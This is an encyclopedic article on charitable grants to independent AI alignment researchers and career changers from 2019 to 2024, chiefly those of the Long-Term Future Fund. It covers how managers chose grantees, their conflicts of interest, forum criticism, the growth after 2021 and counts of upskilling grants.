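# Grants to independent AI alignment researchers and career changers, 2019–2024

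## What the grants paid for and who made them

Between 2019 and 2024, a few charitable funds paid individuals to do AI alignment research or to train for it. Most had no employer or university responsible for their work. A typical grantee sent in a short application, received enough money to live on for some months, and decided from day to day how to use the time. The most active fund was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which collects donations and makes mostly small grants to reduce catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI. These grants grew fast in 2021 and 2022, but funding ran short after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because its founders had been large donors to the same causes. The LTFF announced its closure in August 2026. By then, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million.

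AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems far more capable than any that existed in 2019. Some of it is experimental work on neural networks, and some is closer to mathematics or philosophy. Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science who applied to the LTFF in 2019, worked on the more mathematical side. He wanted to define an agent's impact on its surroundings precisely enough that a machine built to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop.

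### Why people worked outside institutions

Few places paid people to do alignment research in 2019. In *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report on a round of 21 grants, fund manager Oliver Habryka observed that alignment work had come with funding, status and a stable social life only in recent years. Johannes Heidecke, who was raising money for a research camp for newcomers, wrote in his application that established researchers did not have time to supervise large numbers of students. His fundraising gave him a reason to stress the point, but much of the available mentorship was indeed informal, and some newcomers got it by writing to researchers they had never met.

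Although universities had many AI researchers, a student who wanted to work on alignment full time might find no funding for it. Turner, a doctoral student whose teaching post covered his costs, asked the LTFF for money so that he could focus more on alignment. Habryka worried that the ordinary academic route could easily pull people straight into research that makes AI more capable. He considered such research harmful on balance even when the people doing it cared about safety, though he admitted some uncertainty about this.

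There was also a positive case for working alone, which John Wentworth made in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). Wentworth had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first LTFF grant about a year later. He argued that the field does not yet have the right frames for thinking about its own problems, so finding them is a central part of the job. Working alone leaves a researcher free to look for them, rather than adopt a senior researcher's frames by joining their project. He acknowledged that without shared methods, a researcher has to spend a great deal of effort explaining why the problem, the tools and the strategy make sense, both to get useful replies and to get paid. He was also writing for people who already had something like graduate-level technical skills. His argument is much weaker for people still learning to train a neural network,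 and many of the grants went to people in that position.

### Three kinds of grant

A research stipend paid for a person's time while they worked on a stated project. Turner's 2019 grant was of this kind: $30,000, in answer to a request for one or more terms of funding, to work on his thesis and on neighbouring problems. (As a doctoral student he was not independent in the strict sense. The funds drew no sharp line there, and plenty of their grantees had one foot in a university.)

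Upskilling grants paid people to learn. In the same round, the fund gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a doctorate in machine learning. Lummis planned to work through standard textbooks, write well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms (methods by which a program learns from rewards) from scratch, and join a safety reading group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The grant was mainly for this preparation, though Lummis also planned to produce a public index of safety papers.

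Other grants covered a single cost, such as computing time, travel or tuition, often for people who already had another income. In April 2023 the LTFF awarded Naoya Okamoto $7,500 for a university course on the mathematics of machine learning. In February 2023 it awarded Andrei Alexandru $11,300 for the computing costs of fine-tuning language models (training existing models further for a particular purpose).

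A single grant often paid for both research and upskilling. In June 2022, for example, an anonymous grantee received $43,600 for seven months of independent research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, combined with training in machine-learning engineering. The distinction still matters when judging whether the money worked, because the two kinds of funding have different results. A research stipend should produce a paper, a series of blog posts or at least a record of what didn't work. The result of an upskilling grant, if there is one, is a career that may begin only after the money has run out, and by then other people and funders will have contributed to it.

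The sums were small by the standards of AI research. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund reported that its grants over the previous March-to-March year averaged $34,600, including grants for work outside AI. A later appeal to donors, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, estimated that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of career transitions and independent research. At that rate, about $100,000 per person-year, an average grant would have paid for about four months of one person's time.

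### The funders

The LTFF started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. It was one of four funds within EA Funds. *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) describes EA Funds as passing on individuals' donations to work in particular causes. The managers chose the grants, but the charity that held the money had to approve them. In 2019 the Centre turned down one recommended grant because it did not meet the legal requirements for payments to individuals. The problem lasted. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's outgoing lead said that one reason for stopping was the legal complexity of some of the grants he most wanted to make, including grants to individuals.

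According to the same announcement, the managers were mostly part-time because the fund wanted people who spent most of their working hours on research, policy or running organisations, and believed that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund. This left the managers short of time for grantmaking and may also have limited what outsiders knew about the fund. Asya Bergal, stepping down as its chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023) that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund was operating.

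Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest foundation funding AI safety work in these years. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), it usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications. Unknown people with plans are hard to find that way, which left room for a fund that anyone could apply to.

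The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019, runs rounds in which outside evaluators recommend which grants Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, should fund. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators. SFF's grants tend to be large. By the announcement's rough figures, 89 grants in 2025 totalled $35 million, an average of nearly $400,000.

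Two more funders appeared in 2023. Lightspeed Grants, a programme of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, was also funded mainly by Tallinn. It accepted applications from individuals and from projects with no charitable sponsor (*Launching Lightspeed Grants*, 2023). Manifund, founded by Austin Chen, is a platform where all grants are public. It distributes part of its money through regranting, in which chosen individuals each receive a budget and make grants on their own judgement.

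An applicant turned down by one of the five funders could try another, but much of the money came from Tuna and Moskovitz or from Tallinn, and some of the same people read the applications. The LTFF estimated in 2023 that about 40% of its funding had historically come from Open Philanthropy, and Stephen McAleese, in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), put the share at about half. The LTFF had also applied to the SFF for $1–1.5 million, according to its payout report *May 2021* (2021). The person who announced Lightspeed had made grants for both the LTFF and the SFF.

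### How a grant differed from a job

Wentworth describes independent alignment researchers as self-employed, which means they have to work out for themselves what to do, what to prioritize and how to be useful. They have no manager to notice when a project stalls and no colleagues who might already have tried the same idea. The LTFF did not provide health insurance, an office or operations staff, so grantees who needed insurance or a desk had to pay for it, usually out of their stipend.

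Some people liked the arrangement. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 in the year he wrote, set his own agenda, spent about a day on each application and generally had an answer within a month or so. He was a favourable case, though, because he had already received several grants and evidently liked choosing his own direction. Marius Hobbhahn, who had done independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year, warned in *Some advice on independent research* that experiences vary widely, and he worried that bad ones would discourage people. When the fund manager Thomas Larsen recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom's interpretability research in 2023, he also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs at safety organisations, because he thought people generally get more done inside one. Those jobs were hard to get, and Larsen considered the grant a good use of money if Bloom did not get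 one.

In 2019, the LTFF gave $30,000 to Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and was looking for another research post. Habryka argued that researchers with no savings whose jobs have not worked out go into an emergency mode, in which they put short-term income ahead of learning and research. The grant was meant to spare her that. He added that if she came back in six months for more money to do solo research, he would want to spend far more time reading her output first.

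The lack of an employer also made applicants harder for the fund to assess. A university that hires a researcher can look at publications and then watch the person work. People moving into alignment from physics or software had produced little in the field, and often wanted the money to produce a first piece. Of the grants Habryka recommended in April 2019, he felt least confident about the one to Lummis, because he did not know Lummis well and had seen no clear evidence about Lummis's judgement. He went ahead partly because it was the smallest grant of the round and unlikely to do much harm. Light scrutiny is sensible for a single small grant, since a week of a manager's time is worth a fair fraction of $10,000. As a general practice, however, it means that the people with the thinnest records are scrutinised least, because newcomers tend to ask for the least money.

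The fund had little control over a project once it had paid the grant. Habryka wrote that, apart from legal conditions, the only restriction on his grants was that the money go to the proposed project "in some fashion". An organisation could report on the people it supported, whereas a person working alone could report only on themselves. Heidecke's camp, for example, sent its participants questionnaires at intervals and kept track of their publications and career decisions. For three theoretical projects in the 2019 round, another manager, Alex Zhu, arranged for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of alignment, to assess the quality of the work. The fund mentioned no comparable arrangement in its explanations of the grants to Lummis and McCaslin.

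## 2019–2020: the first grants to individuals

Early in 2019 the LTFF took applications for about a month. It then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and its managers reopened applications for another two weeks. They chose 23 of roughly 100 applications, for grants totalling $923,150. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted the list, with reasons for every grant, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Three organisations were to share $250,000: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); and Ought, a non-profit that tried to apply alignment ideas in practice. The other 20 grants were to named individuals, and 16 of them were for between $10,000 and $40,000.

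The Long-Term Future Fund paid for only 21 of the 23 grants, and put the final total at $875,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism turned down one on legal grounds. It was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to recover from burnout and try out new projects. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but the Centre refused that too, as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid instead. The Centre had not yet decided on the other grant, which a private donor also paid for. It was $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction that teaches scientific reasoning, as prizes at mathematics olympiads.

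Most of the individuals were not alignment researchers. One ran a forecasting website, another ran a community centre in Moscow, and another was organising a meeting on biological risks. Five planned to do alignment research or study for it: Orpheus Lummis, Alex Turner, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. Their grants totalled $130,000, about 14% of what the managers recommended. Including Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant for research on AI forecasting and strategy would raise the share to 17%.

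### How the managers chose

The fund had five voting managers and two advisers. They scored applications from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, mostly on their own, and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. They then held a series of video calls to discuss every application that at least one of them liked, and followed up on some with interviews or references. Scores changed a good deal after these calls. Almost every successful application ended with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

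Some managers were unhappy with this, and Oliver Habryka agreed that it favoured applications everyone found vaguely good over ones that anybody was excited about. Partway through the month they tried a new method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, and those grants went ahead mostly on that manager's judgment unless a colleague vetoed them. Each manager also proposed how to spend 45% of the budget, and the fund added up these proposals until the money ran out. The new method added one grant to the list and removed another. This is only weak evidence that the method makes little difference, because the same people had already discussed the applications at length.

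### What the applicants proposed

Attainable Utility Preservation, Turner's way of measuring an agent's impact, compares how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. It penalises the agent for the difference, so it does not need a list of every kind of damage the agent might do. Seizing a factory, for example, would carry a large penalty because it would greatly change what the agent could achieve. Turner also wanted time to think about corrigibility (designing systems that let people correct them or switch them off) and mild optimisation (designing systems that pursue a goal without taking it to extremes).

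Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he saw as the core problems, and other researchers he had talked to agreed. He backed Turner because of how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, asked for advice early, and started on his own ideas long before finishing the usual background reading. He had quickly produced something new and had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team.

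Even so, Habryka wrote that he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of this size, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. Without their enthusiasm, he would have worried that the grant would draw attention away from better approaches. He admitted that he spent too little time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view. Deferring to specialists makes sense for a part-time manager, but here the specialists disagreed, and Habryka didn't explain why the enthusiasts' view should prevail. One possible reason is that a small grant for speculative research requires only a few well-informed people who think the work might succeed, rather than general agreement.

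Another manager, Alex Zhu, wrote up three grants of $30,000 each for what he called deconfusion research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI safety clear enough to reason with. Kunapuli's project drew on biology to study two such ideas, safe exploration (trying new things without causing a disaster) and robustness to distributional shift (continuing to behave well when circumstances change). Kunapuli pointed out that a mutation which helps one organism changes the conditions for all the others, and could in principle bring down the whole ecosystem. Yet most mutations kill neither their host nor the ecosystem, even though both are very complex. He wanted to understand why, and whether the answer would carry over to AI. The analogy is imperfect because an ecosystem can survive the loss of many organisms, whereas alignment researchers worry about mistakes that would be disastrous even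 if they happened only once.

Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, based on its architecture and training. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can "only have thoughts" about patterns on the board and sequences of moves. It cannot represent a plan to take over the world. Developers already make such judgements intuitively, but powerful systems find solutions that nobody expected, and competition gives developers a motive to persuade themselves that a system is safe. A proof would be far better, but much harder to get for a system trained on text about everything than for one that sees only a Go board.

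Girardo's project, which Zhu described in a single sentence, was the most abstract. He was looking for the basic elements a mind could use to build abstractions on top of other abstractions, drawing on several branches of mathematics and on theoretical neuroscience.

Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for all three grants. He said that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the recipient, but a donor could not check either claim. Zhu had also co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, who had been its chief technology officer. He disclosed this when he explained the grant, but did not say whether he had abstained from the vote.

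The MIRI researchers who were to assess the three projects were well qualified to do so, because they worked on this kind of theory themselves. But they would see the results only after the fund had paid, so their assessments could help the fund decide on a second grant but not the first. Zhu mentioned an advance recommendation from a MIRI researcher for only one of the three, Girardo.

In the previous round, the fund had paid for an informal AI safety conference that Lummis ran just after NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Habryka had heard good things about the event, and he also hoped that Lummis would help build up the alignment community in Montreal. People had given him favourable opinions of Lummis, but he had not had time to look into them.

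Lummis received $10,000, the fund's minimum grant. Habryka estimated, very roughly, that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer, so very small ones were hard to justify. One commenter replied that the minimum should then be closer to $2,000, and that the $10,000 minimum gave people a reason to ask for more than they needed. This matters particularly for upskilling, because a course or a few months of part-time study can easily cost less than $10,000.

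McCaslin proposed several questions about the pace of AI progress, including how much computation evolution had used to produce intelligence and how AI systems compare with insects. Habryka recommended the grant partly to give her time to find the right post. He had read a little of her work and liked it, but wrote that this was not his reason. He also relied on advice for start-ups that it is easier to find a new place for someone who has already shown trustworthiness and skill than to find someone completely new. He thought an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust.

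### The argument on the forum

The Long-Term Future Fund's post drew well over 100 comments. When someone asked why so many applications had failed, Habryka's first reason was that he lacked the time to assess some applicants whose plans seemed good. He said this was probably why the grants leaned towards people the managers had already dealt with. One commenter called this understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund where getting a grant did not depend so heavily on living near a manager or otherwise knowing one.

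Habryka disclosed ties to two of the recipients he recommended. He was the main person behind a $20,000 grant for independent research to Connor Flexman, who lived in the same group house as him, and he admitted that he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence. He also recommended $150,000 for CFAR, which gave LessWrong operational support and technically employed him at the time.

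Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with the recipients of about six of the 14 grants he had written up. He said that a recommendation from someone the managers trusted, or a record of good judgement in public discussions, mattered more. One applicant had a reference from the economist Tyler Cowen. Habryka had corresponded with Cowen only once, but he knew Cowen's writing and gave the reference some weight. Another commenter suspected that most of the managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and got to know people socially. Habryka answered that the fund had chosen managers whose networks did not overlap and that he was the only one living there full time. He said he hardly went to parties and judged people mainly by working with them on problems.

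This answers part of the objection, since anyone can post on a public forum and Turner had become known that way. But Habryka had, by his own figures, dealt directly with the recipients of more than half the grants he wrote up, and an applicant with no public writing still needed to know someone the managers trusted.

Another commenter thought that a fund should appoint only managers who had time to vet strangers or, failing that, have them judge the proposals blind. Habryka estimated that assessing an unknown applicant properly took at least five extra hours, and often ten, and he expected that without this work the average grant would do more harm than good. He estimated the extra work for the whole round at 250 to 500 hours, enough to occupy two or three of the five managers full time, and said that most people with the right judgement already had full-time jobs. The commenter still thought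 that two people working for a month did not seem excessive for giving away nearly $1 million. Habryka pointed out that Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people to assess at least $100 million of grants a year, which left them less time per dollar than the LTFF's managers had.

This argument depended largely on his claim that poorly vetted grants would do harm on average, for which he gave no evidence. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the light checks he had accepted for Lummis. Other commenters suggested ways to find the time, such as spending about 5% of the fund's money on administrative staff or asking outside experts to review proposals. Habryka was open to hiring someone part-time, though he was not sure who would manage them or whether the benefit would justify the salary.

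Some critics accepted grants to untested newcomers but expected more from people who had been in the field longer. One thought that Zhu's grantees might deserve a chance to try something new, but that Lee should have had more to show after two years of work in the field. The same commenter thought organisations had a history of applying a lower bar to members of the Bay Area community. Habryka had already written that he was unlikely to support a renewal for Lee without a fairly exciting new project. Another commenter found the description of Flexman's work far too vague. Answering a different question about Flexman, Habryka listed Flexman's earlier experience, which included managing a small hedge fund and scoring well in forecasting tournaments.

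A longer critique, mainly of the olympiad books, argued that a fund the movement recommended to ordinary donors should have evidence for its choices. Habryka thought that grantmakers should back whatever they believe will be most effective, even when their reasons are hard to convey, and then make a real effort to explain them. He added that the fund had warned donors on its website to expect early-stage projects without strong track records. Even with a fuller explanation, though, donors have to trust the manager when the main evidence for funding an individual researcher is a series of good conversations.

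Habryka was less sure how to divide money between individuals and organisations. He considered MIRI one of the most competent teams in the field but recommended only $50,000 for it, because it was already well funded and another dollar would achieve less there. This bothered him because, if a few projects matter vastly more than the rest, a fund should keep giving to its best guesses rather than make many small grants. But he found it difficult to tell in advance which projects those were, and backing a wide range is one way to find out. Too much money can also lead an organisation to hire too many people or lose its focus.

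One commenter estimated that the 20 grants to individuals, worth 73% of the money, went to opportunities that other donors would have missed. This is too generous, because another of the EA Funds split the cost of Lucius Caviola's postdoctoral research, two other funders had already supported the forecasting project of a grantee listed as Jacob L., and private donors paid for Lee and the olympiad books.

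The EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, offered a cheaper way to support people between jobs. It housed people working on effective altruism projects for little or nothing, and one comment put the cost at about $7,500 per person per year, so $30,000 would support four people for a year. Habryka liked the hotel as a safety net and thought he would probably recommend a grant in a coming round. He worried that it would gather dedicated young people who had failed to get jobs or grants, and that they might become isolated from the wider community and come into conflict with it. The August grants did not include the hotel.

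When asked how the fund would follow up on grants, Habryka said the managers did not have time to do so routinely. He said he would instead look closely at people's earlier grants when they reapplied, which he expected many to do. Under this plan, nobody would look closely at the grants of people who did not reapply, whether because their project had failed or because it had led to a job.

### The later rounds of 2019 and 2020

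The next round was less than half the size. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), 13 grantees received $415,697. (The fund's forum post on the same round gives $439,197, but the individual grants in the payout report add up to the lower figure.) About 73% of the money went to individuals rather than to organisations or established group projects such as the AI Safety Camp, compared with about 55% of the money paid in April. Most of the difference is due to CFAR. The managers recommended another $150,000 for it in August but did not end up paying it. With that grant included, the individual share would have been 54%.

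Four people received a total of $83,000, about a fifth of the round, for alignment research or preparation for it. Joar Skalse got $10,000 to learn machine learning so he could start useful safety research sooner. Stag Lynn got $23,000 to spend a year on programming, neuroscience, game theory and other subjects. Zhu argued that Lynn would do more good this way than by finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job, though Zhu was not yet sure what projects Lynn would pursue. Habryka added that Lynn had done well in mathematics olympiads, which Habryka considered one of the best predictors of future work on the core problems of AI safety.

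Lynn was living with Zhu and helping him with odd jobs at the time of the grant, so Zhu included a second manager's opinion. The August report explicitly notes such connections, including for three of the four grants that Zhu wrote up. In a forum exchange headed *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one manager described the procedure. Managers recorded possible conflicts in the spreadsheet, and their colleagues decided whether the person should withdraw from voting. Any manager could also veto any grant. Up to then, colleagues had always agreed with the person's own view on whether to withdraw.

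MIRI's role also grew. It had offered an internship to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who received $30,000 for roughly 18 months of mathematical research on self-reference. He was to report his progress regularly to MIRI's researchers and get their feedback. This was closer to supervision than April's plan to assess finished work, and he might learn that an idea was failing while he still had money to try another. Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics doctoral student and a friend of Zhu's since university, received $20,000. A MIRI researcher had recommended him, and he planned to write a paper for MIRI to evaluate.

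In the August report, Habryka explained how far the grants were from his ideal. He could choose only among the people who applied, and he often backed a project because it was one of very few of its type and passed what he called "a moderate bar for quality". He roughly estimated that the August round was about 25% less cost-effective than April's.

In November 2019 the fund made 15 grants worth $466,000, which brought its three rounds that year to about $1.76 million. John Wentworth, the former data scientist who later wrote the guide to independent research, received $30,000. This time the fund explained its grants only briefly, which Habryka (2019) attributed to more commitments than usual, including internal restructuring and fundraising. Habryka planned to give more detail within a few weeks, and noted that the short explanations reflected the managers' shared view more than usual.

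Reports also took longer to come out, and the one on the April 2020 round did not appear on the forum until September. The fund continued to make grants for career changes. The Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from the fund's database, lists a $40,000 grant in January 2020 for Tushant Jha to work on long-term strategy and alignment while building skills for a career in them.

The November 2020 round supported ten projects with up to $355,000, and the fund made a separate grant of up to $150,000 outside the normal cycle. Habryka reported in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2020 grant recommendations* that applications had tripled since the previous round, while the number that the managers scored highly had doubled. The managers therefore had to read more weak applications to find each good one.

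## 2021–2022: from dozens of grants to hundreds

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) spent $1.4 million in 2020. Early in 2021 it expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, and the grants in its three reports for 2021 total about $4.7 million. It supported 18 grantees with $982,469 in July alone (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*), and 34 grantees with $2.08 million from August to December (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *December 2021*). Over the sixteen months from January 2022, it made 327 grants worth $12.16 million (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*).

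| Period | Grants | Money | Average grant | Accepted, excluding desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to early April 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,100 | – |
| July 2021 | 18 | $0.98 million | $54,600 | – |
| August to December 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | $61,200 | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 | 50.0% |

The fund went from making about seven grants a month in late 2021 to about twenty. The amount it granted per month only nearly doubled, because the average grant was smaller. The typical grant probably shrank less than the average did, since three grants of $250,000 or more made up nearly 40% of the money in late 2021.

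Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The managers hardly became more selective, accepting 54% of the applications they fully assessed in late 2021 and 50.0% in the following period. The second figure falls to 37.4% if desk rejections (refusals at first screening) are included, which means the managers rejected about a quarter of applications without a full assessment. The Long-Term Future Fund's figures for March 2022 to March 2023 give a lower acceptance rate of 30% (263 grants from 878 applications), but the 878 probably include applications that had been withdrawn or were still awaiting a decision.

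### Applying at any time

Until 2021 the fund took applications in rounds. Under EA Funds' published timetable for 2021, someone who missed the 7 March deadline had to wait until 13 June to apply and until 9 July for a decision. This was a long time for someone whose contract was ending or who had to answer a job offer.

In mid-2021 the LTFF stopped using application rounds. EA Funds began accepting applications at any time and aimed to decide on most within 21 days and all within 42. It offered grants from $1,000 to $500,000 for, among other things, career exploration and student scholarships. The first commenter on the announcement, who had received LTFF money, knew of people who would have applied earlier but found no round open and did something they thought less valuable instead.

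EA Funds had wanted most applicants to get a response within 21 days, but the fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. Successful applicants then waited another one to six weeks for the money, because EA Funds had to complete its checks and made payments in monthly batches. They could still usually expect the money within about two months of deciding to apply.

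EA Funds had also cut its minimum grant to $1,000, from the $10,000 that a commenter had criticised in 2019.

### More money and more applicants

The new money came mostly from large donors. By July 2021, Jaan Tallinn had given the LTFF $675,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the second half of the year, the managers applied to bigger institutions so that they could make every grant they thought worthwhile, and they received two large grants at the end of 2021. Bergal and colleagues expected that small donors could no longer sustain the fund at its new size. In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money. The FTX Future Fund, a new foundation financed by the founders of FTX, also made grants that year.

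Paying people to study had been legally awkward, but it also became easier. In late 2021 the managers backed $60,000 for Peter Hartree, who had worked for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, to pursue independent study and a few special projects. They passed the grant to a private donor because the public benefit of independent study can be hard to prove. They did the same with $50,000 for six months of open-ended research by John Wentworth, but said that EA Funds planned to make such grants itself in future. In August 2022 the LTFF gave Simon Skade $35,625 for three months of independent study of the alignment problem. Skade was to publish what he learned, which would have made a public benefit easier to show, although the fund did not give this as the reason. By 2023 EA Funds' legal team had asked for a note on upskilling in the fund's report. The note explained that one of the fund's charitable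 purposes was to encourage capable people to learn about catastrophic risks and perhaps change careers.

Many of the new applicants came from courses and mentoring programmes that had hardly existed in 2019. The most important was SERI MATS (later just MATS), which paired newcomers with established alignment researchers for eight weeks in a shared office in Berkeley. The LTFF gave it $316,000 in June 2022, when it had seven mentors. A year later it had 15, and still had many more qualified applicants than places. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the grant, thought MATS fellows had fewer natural routes into a job with a manager than interns at an organisation did. Many fellows applied to the LTFF instead.

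The fund was therefore helping to create demand for its own grants. Seven grants in Bergal and colleagues' table, totalling about $461,000, paid people to continue their work after MATS. The programme itself received $343,000 in the same period, including $27,000 for work its organisers had already done. Funding both is reasonable if the first eight weeks show who is worth supporting for longer. It also committed the fund to rising costs, because each new group of fellows would produce more applicants.

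Other grants had a similar effect. In late 2021 the fund gave $305,000 to PIBBSS, a summer fellowship for people from fields outside AI. Evan Hubinger, who assessed the grant, worried that some fellows might not stay in AI safety, but thought the fund would at least find out whether they did. In 2022 the fund gave Marius Hobbhahn $50,000 to try out a programme for nudging promising people into AI safety faster, and Jessica Cooper $234,121 for the trial of a London organisation that hoped to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold.

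In the comments on EA Funds' announcement, one reader described the LTFF's managers as sceptical of independent researchers, and pointed to an outside analysis of a small sample of the fund's grants in which independent researchers had done better than organisations. One of the managers objected, saying they knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. The same manager thought independent research could produce great things, but hesitated over some applicants because it would waste their talents and might leave them with bad experiences.

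The commenter answered that a doctorate that goes wrong wastes far more time, since it lasts five to ten times as long, and that the fund paid for doctorates too. The manager was even more reluctant to recommend graduate school, but did not accept that the risk rises in proportion to the length, because people often quit a doctorate that doesn't suit them. The commenter then suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. The manager believed the fund had done this a few times. This is a sensible safeguard for someone testing whether they like the work, although a person living on a stipend loses their income by using it.

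### Shorter explanations

The fund took on more managers, but not enough to keep up. In spring 2021 it had three regular managers and three guests, who served temporarily under close supervision. By mid-2023 it had four permanent managers and five guests. Habryka estimated in 2019 that assessing a stranger properly took at least five extra hours. At that rate, assessing 69 strangers a month would have taken at least 345 extra hours, roughly the work of two full-time people, and most of the managers had other jobs.

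Written explanations were the first thing to decline as the number of grants grew, but the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report still contained long ones. In it, for example, Adam Gleave explained his reasoning about extra money for doctoral students. He guessed that $20,000 a year, spent on things like a cleaner and better equipment, would give a student another two to eight productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 per extra hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, lean towards paying $100 and lean against paying $200. This detail let donors challenge his estimates and helped students see what kind of case might persuade him.

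By the end of the year, the fund's explanations of its grants were often only a few sentences long. Bergal and colleagues blamed the short explanations on the larger number of grants and the managers' limited time, and warned that most future grants would get a one-sentence summary. When the fund gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth, Habryka wrote that he had little information on Eziz but was excited about more people working with Wentworth.

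Bergal and colleagues gave reasons for 15 grants in their report on 2022 and early 2023, under 5% of the total. The report appeared in mid-2023, up to a year and a half after the decisions it covered. Since 2021, grantees had also been able to opt out of public reports. Two did so in late 2021, and 52 did so in the next period. Those 52 grantees received $1.41 million.

Slow reporting could make the LTFF look inactive to donors. Late in 2021, a reader of the EA Funds announcement concluded from the LTFF's published balance that it had probably made no grants since April. EA Funds replied that its funds had made dozens of grants since their last reports.

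### How many grants paid people to learn

The one-line descriptions in the table for January 2022 to April 2023 allow a rough count. This count includes every grant whose description mentions upskilling, study or a course in machine learning or AI safety, a move into an AI safety career, or AI safety research described as independent. It excludes grants for university degrees, grants only for AI governance, and research stipends whose descriptions do not use the word "independent".

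By this rule there were 46 grants, worth $1,085,555 in total, with a median of about $14,300. They made up 14% of the 327 grants and 9% of the money. All but four involved some learning or a change of career. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 52 unlisted grants may also qualify.

The rule counts upskilling grants reasonably well but misses much of the independent research. It leaves out dozens of people who received stipends for alignment work, with no sign of an employer or a degree, under descriptions such as "research stipend". One of them is Wentworth, who received $180,000 in September 2022 for a year of work. His first grant in 2019 was $30,000. Including these stipends would at least triple the total.

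The smallest of the 46 grants was $745, for Ardysatrio Haroen to join ML Safety Scholars, a course for beginners. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of upskilling to see whether alignment suited her, and $5,000 seven months later to learn by working on an experiment that Hubinger had proposed. Simon Möller received $65,000 to spend six months working through a published curriculum and completing a project. The larger grants included $96,000 to Chu Chen for a year of upskilling in alignment research and $110,000 to an anonymous grantee for another year-long plan.

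Besides the length of a grant, the managers also considered what a person could earn in industry where they lived and how much they had asked for, so two people doing much the same thing could receive very different sums. Luca De Leo received $14,000 for twelve months of studying and getting into AI safety research, about a seventh of what Chen received for the same time.

Nineteen of the 46 grants were below the old $10,000 minimum. If EA Funds had kept that minimum, the recipients would have had to ask for more, cover their own costs or go without.

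The fund gave at most a line of explanation for each of the 42 grants for learning or a career change, so readers cannot tell why it chose these people over others. Of the recipients across all 46 grants, 17 are anonymous, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out what they did next. Most of the grants were small, but together they total more than the fund's entire first round in 2019, when it gave reasons for every grant.

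### Open Philanthropy's funding for career changes

Open Philanthropy began to fund individuals' careers in 2020, mainly through graduate study. In an early call for applications, it invited people at the start of their careers who wanted to help improve the long-term future. It later renamed the scheme "career development and transition funding" and opened it to people further along in their careers. It also made clear that it would pay for independent study, unpaid internships and periods of career exploration, as it had already been doing.

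Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* lists examples of suitable applicants, including a recent physics PhD who wants six months to follow a machine learning curriculum and try some interpretability projects, and a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to study and consider their options. The LTFF was funding very similar plans at the time. Open Philanthropy would also consider funding law school, journalism school or a professor's sabbatical.

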